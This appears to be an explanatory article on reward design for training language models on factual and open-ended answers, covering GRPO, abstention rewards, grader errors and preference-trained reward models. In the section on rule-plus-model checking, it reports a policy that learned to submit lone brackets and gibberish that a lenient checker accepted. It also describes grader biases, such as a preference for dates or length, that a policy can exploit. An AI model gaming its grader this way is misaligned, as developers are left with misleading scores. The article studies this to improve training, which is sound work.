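# Reward signals for open-ended generation when no reference answer exists

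## What a reward signal is and why open-ended answers lack a key

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to follow instructions from worked examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, it answers prompts and some procedure grades the answers. Researchers call the model in this stage the policy. The reward signal is the grade, a single number for each answer, which the policy learns to raise.

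The method has helped most in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a stored one or run the code against tests. It has helped less with factual writing. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The share of false or unsupported statements in their long answers was 10 and 13 percentage points higher than in comparable models without that training. The researchers suspect that training aimed at logic and code had neglected factuality.

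A short-form task has one name, date, number or phrase as its correct answer. For example, the answer to "In what year was Marie Curie born?" is 1867. A developer can store that answer, called a reference answer or key, and compare responses with it. Many different texts of a paragraph or more could satisfy a long-form or open-ended task, such as "Write a short account of Marie Curie's life", so there is no single correct text to store as a key.

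### How a reward trains a policy

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers, which differ because a language model draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. The grading procedure scores each answer, and an update then shifts the model's weights so that higher-scoring answers become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score usually applies to the whole answer, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This matters little when the answer is a birth year, but in a 300-word account, a true sentence beside two false ones becomes less likely along with them.

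Most training of this kind pursues one objective:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy writes, r(x, y) the reward, and E the average over prompts and answers. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which compares the policy π with π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under π than under π₀, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed. An answer that has become eight times more likely contributes ln 8, about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 its reward must be roughly 0.2 higher to offset the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀ and leaves it less room to increase the reward.

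Developers add the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want. The starting model already writes fluent, relevant prose, and a reward that measures only factual accuracy does nothing to preserve those qualities. The penalty's weight, β, is typically small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 and 0.003 for two sizes of model.

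The objective leaves open how to turn scores into changes. A common answer is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The older standard method trained a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. Each answer i gets an advantage:

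Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers the birth-year question four times, and a program compares each answer with the key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If three answers match, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
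| She was born in 1867. | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 7 November 1867 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 1865 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its likelihood unchanged. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the formula for the standard deviation. The other common formula divides by three where this one divides by four, and gives advantages of +0.5 and −1.5. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, skips the division by the standard deviation and keeps the values in the third column. Lambert describes a trade-off in which dividing biases training toward prompts where nearly all answers get the same reward, but those prompts include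 the hard ones that only one answer in the group got right.

This arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. Four accounts of Curie's life with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 would receive advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, and training would proceed just as smoothly. The hard part is deciding how to score the accounts.

### Three cases

Much of the literature divides tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The Curie account fits neither category, because whether she won two Nobel Prizes is a matter of fact, but no definitive text exists to compare the account with. It is more useful to separate three cases.

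*A key exists.* The birth-year question is an example. A reward is called verifiable when it comes from checking an answer against a key, a test or a proof. The check may be simple or hard. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes problems that a plain rule can grade from those where a grader must reason to see that two expressions are equal.

*No answer key exists, but each statement can be checked against the facts.* A person can check "Curie was born in Warsaw" in an encyclopedia, for example. But checking every statement this way is expensive: Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer. At that price, checking the roughly 16,000 answers in their own fairly small training run would have cost about $64,000. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and checking the answers from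 one pass through a pool that size would have cost about $37 million.

*No key exists, and quality is partly a matter of judgement.* Competent biographers would disagree about how much of the account should go to radium and how much to the mobile X-ray units of the First World War, and about whether its tone should be warm or dry. Further research would not settle these disagreements.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a similar division based on how far the available information determines the correct output. In "fully verifiable" tasks the prompt alone determines it, in "ideally verifiable" tasks the prompt plus some missing information would, and in "unverifiable" tasks nothing would. The two schemes classify short factual questions differently. Majumdar calls them ideally verifiable, since the model may lack a fact that a search could supply.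 For training, these questions have a key as long as the grader has the correct answer, such as "1867".

The Curie account fits both the second and third cases. Each sentence can be checked separately, but the choice, weight and order of the sentences cannot. The account also meets both conditions that *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) sets for calling a behaviour open-ended: no easy automatic check exists, and many different answers would be satisfactory.

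One could still fit the biography task into the first case by storing a good biography and rewarding resemblance to it. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that several methods built on reference answers had been tried only on answers of around ten words. Where researchers had applied the idea to open-ended tasks with BLEU, a measure of shared runs of words, the signal was noisy and missed key content. BLEU would score a copy of the stored biography with the birth year changed to 1876 above a sound biography that another writer had worded differently, because the copy keeps nearly all of the original wording.

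### Claims, precision and the missing list

Rewarding factuality requires defining what counts as a failure of it. Such failures are usually called hallucinations, but the meaning of the term has changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it first referred to machine translation output that was unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization, it came to mean anything the source document does not support, even if true. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, defines hallucination relative to the model's training data, so a statement that is merely out of date does not count. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use the term for plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces when it could have admitted uncertainty. These distinctions matter little to someone reading an account of Curie's life. A broad definition serves that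 reader best, one that counts any factual claim that is false or unsupported by reliable sources as a hallucination.

A checker compares each claim in an answer with the evidence, where a claim is a single checkable factual statement. "Born in Warsaw in 1867, Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains four claims, and "she remains an inspiration" contains none. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its factual precision is F/T and its detail level is F. Chen, Asai and colleagues report a hallucination rate, which is one minus the precision for long answers but the share of wrong answers for short questions, so figures from the two settings are not directly comparable.

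Precision looks like a ready-made reward. Three invented answers to the Curie prompt show what is wrong with it.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Detail level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| A paragraph | 20 | 18 | 90% | 18 |
| Two pages | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45 |

Most people who asked for a short account would take the paragraph, perhaps after fixing its two errors. But the single sentence scores highest on precision, and the two pages score highest on detail level, despite their fifteen unsupported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues observe that a model can state one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake, though both answers would score 100% on precision. A policy that learns from precision alone can therefore score well by writing very little. Adding detail to the reward prevents this, but neither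 number measures whether the facts answer the question, so a policy can still score well with irrelevant facts. The paper's extreme example is a model that recites the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every prompt.

Precision is usually paired with recall, which *LongRecall* (2025) defines as the fraction of a reference set of facts that the generated facts cover. Nobody has a reference set of the facts that belong in an answer about Curie's life. Whether her daughters' names belong in it, for example, depends on who is asking and on what they mean by "short".

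Researchers have tried two substitutes. VeriScore, a widely used claim-checking program, divides the number of supported claims by a constant, the median number of claims it extracted from answers in the same dataset. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject this, partly because the result can exceed 1. With a constant of 20, the two-page account above would have a recall of 225%. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) agree that such targets are brittle and instead build a list of facts for each prompt. Their system retrieves documents, extracts the facts in them, and has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. The top-rated facts form the list. This gives a more sensible number than a fixed constant does, but the ratings and the cut-off are themselves judgements about what a good account contains, so building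 the list raises the third case again.

### Random errors and errors that lean

Any procedure that supplies the reward will sometimes accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The rate of these errors is less informative than it seems, because it also matters whether they are random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if it depends on something in the prompt or the text, such as a keyword. A fact-checker that misjudges one claim in twenty, whatever the claim's wording or topic, makes random errors. One that accepts any claim with an exact date in it makes systematic errors, and a policy can learn to supply dates.

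Under GRPO, a grader's consistent bias does more harm than uniform leniency or random error. Adding 0.1 to every score in a group raises the mean by 0.1 and leaves each advantage unchanged. But if four accounts all deserve 0.60 and the grader adds 0.02 to the two longer ones, the mean is 0.61, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong. If the extra 0.02 fell at random, it would favour shorter accounts as often as longer ones, and its effects would mostly cancel over many groups. A bias toward length instead rewards longer answers every time. Long answers also leave more room for such biases, because they can vary in length, tone, vagueness and choice of topic, while a birth year can vary in little but the year.

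*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls.

### Where a score can come from without a key

The oldest source of reward signals is human preference. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, usually through a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, and then scores new answers by itself. Automatic fact-checkers can replace people by marking the more accurate of two answers as better, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy on those preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the checkers are fast enough, they can also run during training and score each new answer claim by claim. Instead of counting claims, Chen,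 Asai and colleagues gave an answer 1 if the retrieved documents contradicted nothing in it and 0 otherwise. Prasad and colleagues used small classifiers called probes to estimate from the model's internal activity how likely a claim is to be false. For qualities that require judgement, a rubric lists weighted criteria for each prompt, which a language model checks one by one. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) credits this kind of grading with richer supervision than a single overall score.

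## Scoring short answers against a known key

To grade a short answer, a program extracts it from the response, normalises it, compares it with the key and outputs a number, usually 1 or 0. The number can be a test score for a finished model or a reward for one in training.

Extraction matters because models rarely reply with only the answer. In mathematics, developers usually tell the model to put its final result inside a formatting command that draws a box around it. The program then reads only the contents of the box. This simplifies the check, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *TinyV*. Normalisation removes differences that don't affect correctness, such as capital letters, stray spaces or a final full stop.

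The response can be compared with the key using written rules. The simplest rule requires identical text, while more elaborate programs parse formulas and can recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5. Alternatively, a language model receives the question, the key and the response, and judges whether the response agrees with the key. If the question is when Curie was born, the model only has to judge whether "the autumn of 1867" and "7 November 1867" match closely enough for the question, which it can do without having learned her birth date.

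In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For exam questions from many subjects, the share was 45.4%. They therefore used a language model as the checker and instructed it to output only 1 or 0. They also tried a softer reward based on the probability of the checker's verdict. If the checker outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the reward is 0.8, and if it outputs 0 with probability 0.8, the reward is 0.2.

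### Writing questions that have one answer

How easily a short answer can be graded depends largely on how the question is written. In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each required to have a single, indisputable answer. "When was Marie Curie born?" would fail this requirement, because the year, the month and the full date are all reasonable replies. A typical SimpleQA question instead asks on what day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. Each question also came with at least two web sources, supplied by different people.

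Despite these precautions, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong answers in the key, near-duplicate questions and a lopsided choice of topics. For example, 119 questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Nearly a third of all answers were dates and almost a quarter were people's names, so a model that was bad at dates would have looked worse at facts in general than it was. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions.

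| Reason for removing questions | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Another question used the same source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Another question was very similar | 431 | 2,664 |
| The source's publisher restricts the use of its pages by AI developers | 809 | 1,855 |
| The topic or type of answer was too common | 637 | 1,218 |
| The question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted | 145 | 1,073 |
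| Leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Only the fifth row concerns the correctness of the key. It counts the removal of 12% of the questions remaining at that point, and the researchers corrected some other keys without removing the questions. The original set may have had a lower error rate than this, because when the researchers chose among similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and a question with a wrong key is likely to be among them.

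The grader also needed repairs. SimpleQA uses a language model to sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. To find cases that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the model grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were one problem. The key for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282, and the grader had marked 8,333 as incorrect. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, while small counts still require an exact match. After this change, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model's knowledge had not changed.

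The grader now marks a response as not attempted if it names several candidates without settling on one, so a model can't get credit by listing every plausible name. If a response says "I'm not sure" but settles on one name, the grader marks it correct or incorrect based on that name.

The headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 52.3. Both models have since been superseded, and their scores measure only recall from memory. Models with search tools already scored almost perfectly at the time.

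### Errors that remain in the check

Suppose a program accepts only answers identical to the key, "1867". Of the four answers to the birth-year question in the earlier example, only the bare "1867" would pass. "She was born in 1867" and "7 November 1867" would earn 0, the same as "1865". The bare answer would receive an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training would discourage two correct answers as much as the wrong one.

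Real checkers are less crude, but they err in the same direction. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based programs on answers from a strong open model. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the program accepts.

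| Program | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl Math Verifier | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math Verifier | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math Verifier | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The mathematics column averages four datasets. Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in general science, so almost every answer these programs accepted was correct. But on science questions, two of the three rejected more than half of the correct answers. In one typical mathematics failure, the key gave an angle as π/4 and the model gave it as 45°. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

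Xu and colleagues collected about 226,000 answers that a rule-based program had rejected and had two language models grade them again. Both models marked 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Correct answers were wrongly rejected most often because of differences in language, especially where the key or the answer contained ordinary words, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

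A figure of 38.5% is compatible with a recall of about 0.9 because the first is a share of rejected answers and the second is a share of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and the checker's recall is 0.9. The checker rejects 8.5 correct answers along with the 15 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. This share grows as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same.

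Such rejections also waste training data. Early in one training run, the rule-based program marked every answer wrong for half of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. For the other 15% of questions, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but learned nothing, because the program gave every answer in the group a reward of 0.

Language models used as checkers tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi, who compiled the figures for rule-based programs in their October 2026 synthesis, also report an experiment by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A language model with access to the key accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

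The false positive rate is more informative than precision, which depends on how often the graded model is right. With the error rates that Cai and colleagues found, a language-model checker would have a precision of 96% on a model that is right nine times in ten, but only 71% on one that is right half the time. A developer who measured the checker's precision on a strong model could easily overlook how often the checker accepts wrong answers.

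Other evidence on language-model checkers is more favourable. Su and colleagues compared the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa exceeded 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for college-level questions from many subjects. The two models therefore apply a key in much the same way, though they could still share mistakes. Learned checkers can also err towards rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

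Leniency is more worrying if a policy can trigger it. Huang and colleagues submitted worthless answers to 471 problems. Some were a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, and others were text written to look like an explanation. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters accepted 29.7% of the single symbols and 61.6% of the fake explanations. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted very few, and so did xVerify, which was trained to output a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers think a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the model writes out its reasoning.

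A common compromise is to apply the rules first and have a language model check only the answers they reject. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, it averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, against 55.0 with rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. This method recovers correct answers in unusual forms, but it also sends every wrong answer to the more lenient checker. When they used a language model they had trained specifically for checking, the gain almost disappeared, because the policy learned to submit lone brackets and gibberish, which the checker accepted.

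### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A grader with a key can classify a response as right, wrong or giving no answer, as SimpleQA's grader does. A developer can then choose a separate reward for giving no answer. Kalai and colleagues explain why that choice matters.

Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by memorising them. The researchers relate generating valid statements to the simpler task of telling valid statements from random errors. Any language model can do this simpler task by calling a statement valid if it assigns that statement a high enough probability. The researchers prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task, provided that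 there are many more possible errors than valid statements and the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. One consequence is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know such facts, but the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that has a probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know."

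Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam in which students lose nothing by bluffing. They point out that a model that always guesses will score higher on most tests than an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They conclude that more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests penalise uncertainty, and they call for a change in how the main tests are scored.

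A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. The expected score from answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

Answering pays if this is greater than zero, which happens when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident, and with c = 3, if it is more than 75% confident. With c = 0, the threshold is zero, as in an ordinary exam. A developer who wants answers only above 90% confidence should set c to 9.

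The choice of c can reverse a ranking. The table below applies c to the results Haas and colleagues published for four of the models they tested. All figures are percentages of questions or points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | +11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | +7.2 | −80.2 |
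| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | −19.7 | −138.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | +2.9 | −29.7 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks last of the four models by correct answers, third with c = 1 and first with c = 3. But with c = 3, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by abstaining on every question. Claude Opus 4 abstained on most questions but was right on only 54% of those it attempted, far below the 75% needed to break even at c = 3. None of the models was told about a penalty, so the table provides little evidence of how well they could have adapted to one.

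The threshold carries over to GRPO, with the policy's success rate in place of its confidence. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive if the group's mean reward is negative. That happens when there are fewer than c times as many correct answers as wrong ones, or when the share of correct answers among those attempted is below c/(1 + c). The policy doesn't have to state its confidence. If it attempts a question several times and is mostly wrong, GRPO with c = 1 makes abstaining more likely.

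### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with this reward, setting c to 1, and compared it with a binary reward that gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else. The difference is clearest in a group that contains one abstention and one wrong answer.

| Response | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Ternary reward | Ternary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
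| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under the binary reward, both responses score −1, which is also the group's mean, so neither has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from the group. Under the ternary reward, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the update favours the abstention. If a correct answer joins the group, the binary reward does produce an update, but it penalises abstentions and errors equally. The binary reward therefore never favours abstention, and in the experiments abstention fell almost to zero.

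The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, open models from Meta and Alibaba. The researchers trained them on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, both with and without retrieved documents to consult. A language model with access to the key did the grading. They summarised the results in a truthfulness score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents:

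| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The ternary reward led to half as many errors as the binary one, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower. The model was still more accurate than before training. Without retrieved documents, when the models had to answer from memory, training reduced both accuracy and errors. Averaged over the four question sets, Llama's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and its errors from 53.1% to 20.5%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and its errors from 61.4% to 12.9%.

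The model trained with the ternary reward abstained mostly on questions where it should have. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. The model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If right answers earn +1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability *p* of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 thus set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The share of abstentions rose with the reward, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. A reward of 0 gave the best truthfulness score, as one would expect, because that score also counts an abstention as zero. The model trained with 0.5 had the fewest errors, at 15.8%, so someone who considers a wrong answer much worse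 than none might prefer it.

This kind of reward depends heavily on the checker. When the researchers replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule during training, the policy ended up abstaining on almost every question. It answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and, judging by its truthfulness score of −3.6, almost none correctly.

The threshold may explain why. A checker that accepts only a fraction r of correct answers, and no wrong ones, lowers the policy's chance of reward from p to rp. With c = 1, answering is then better than abstaining only if rp exceeds 0.5. If r is 0.58, the best recall in the general science test above, the policy must be at least 86% likely to be right. If r is 0.47, abstaining is always better, even when the policy is certain to be right. A binary reward avoids this problem because abstaining is never rewarded. Rules strict enough to avoid false positives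 can therefore do serious harm when abstention is an option.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Even with a language-model grader, the ternary reward can fail. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Early in training with the ternary reward, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. The effect was strongest with a small batch of 64 per update, and the policy soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned 0, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped. The researchers call this the abstention trap.

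They traced it to the mix of responses within groups. Among groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, the most common kind had only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, abstaining gets a positive advantage whatever the size of the penalty. Rewarding abstention is right when the model cannot answer the question. But the updates for all questions change the same weights, so a long run of such groups can make the model more cautious on every question before it has learned which ones it can answer.

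Wei and colleagues had tried to account for what a model can answer by sampling 256 answers to each question before training and labelling the question as beyond the model's knowledge if every answer was wrong. Rewarding abstention on those questions did not improve on the plain ternary reward, perhaps because the labels became outdated as the model learned. KARL instead labels each question during training, using the answers just sampled for it. If at least one answer is correct, the question counts as answerable, and wrong answers and abstentions both receive −1. If none is correct, abstentions receive +1 and wrong answers −1.

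This reward alone does not remove the trap, since abstentions still score higher than wrong answers in groups without a correct answer. KARL therefore splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. This half builds the model's accuracy, while the other half keeps it abstaining sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

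The mixture of rewards in the first stage matters. When that stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never resumed, because GRPO can reinforce only responses that the policy still produces. When it used only the new reward, accuracy on Natural Questions ended at 36.0%, compared with 42.7% for the even mixture.

| Natural Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
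|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen, prompt only | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL avoided the loss of accuracy seen with the ternary reward, and both models ended up more accurate than before training. Whether it is better overall depends on how serious an error is. Gao and colleagues rank it first on a reliability score that penalizes heavy abstention. On the truthfulness score, KARL beats the ternary reward for Llama, 26.0 to 23.4, but scores lower for Qwen, 2.1 to 6.8. With c = 3, it scores lower for both.

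KARL treats a question as answerable if at least one answer in the group is correct. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, a group of eight will contain at least one correct answer 57% of the time, and in those groups abstaining earns the same −1 as an error. A fixed penalty with c = 1 would usually favour abstaining on such a question. KARL therefore encourages answers at much lower confidence, which helps the model use partial knowledge but also explains many of its extra errors.

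Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is less suited to long answers. A 300-word account of Curie's life can contain seventeen correct claims, two wrong ones and an admission that the writer is unsure of a date.

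## Reward models trained on preferences and what they miss about facts

A reader can say which of two 300-word accounts of Curie's life is better without counting the claims in either. Preference training relies on this ability. Annotators choose between two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which an extra layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, the reward.

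### The Bradley-Terry model

Training needs a link between these numbers and the annotators' choices. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of answers A and B to prompt x, and d is the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

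The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives account A a score of 1.2 and account B a score of 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the model predicts with 62% probability that an annotator will choose A. If the annotator does choose A, the loss is 0.47, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 0.97, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 1.6 times as large.

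| Gap in favour of A | Probability of choosing A | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so no particular score marks an answer as true or even acceptable. If both accounts give the wrong birth year, the labeler still picks one, and training raises its score relative to the other.

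### When both answers are acceptable

Annotators often have to choose between two answers they find equally good. Their choice may then depend on the headings, a warmer tone or an extra paragraph. The loss treats this label like any other, so training raises the winner's score through whatever features distinguish the two texts. Random choices cancel out over many pairs, but if 60% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The reward model then learns a bonus for length, which it can also apply to inaccurate answers.

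*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how decisively reward models choose between two responses. One of them, the large open model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% when most annotators called the pair a tie.

### How confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, provided early direct evidence on how well preferences capture facts. Their prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. One group of crowdworkers checked the responses for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. The researchers then used regression to estimate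 how much each type of error lowered the rating, and found that factual errors lowered it much less than refusals, which had the largest effect.

The crowdworkers also had trouble judging facts separately from other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers written for a different prompt. The instructions asked for factuality in absolute terms, so the mismatch should not have counted as a factual error, but the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

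A second experiment varied the style. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two others asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
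|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The assertive answers had the second-highest error rate according to the researchers and the lowest according to the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers found about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in answers with ordinary wording, about a tenth as many in assertive answers, and more than half as many in cautious ones. The cautious answers may really have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and assert less.

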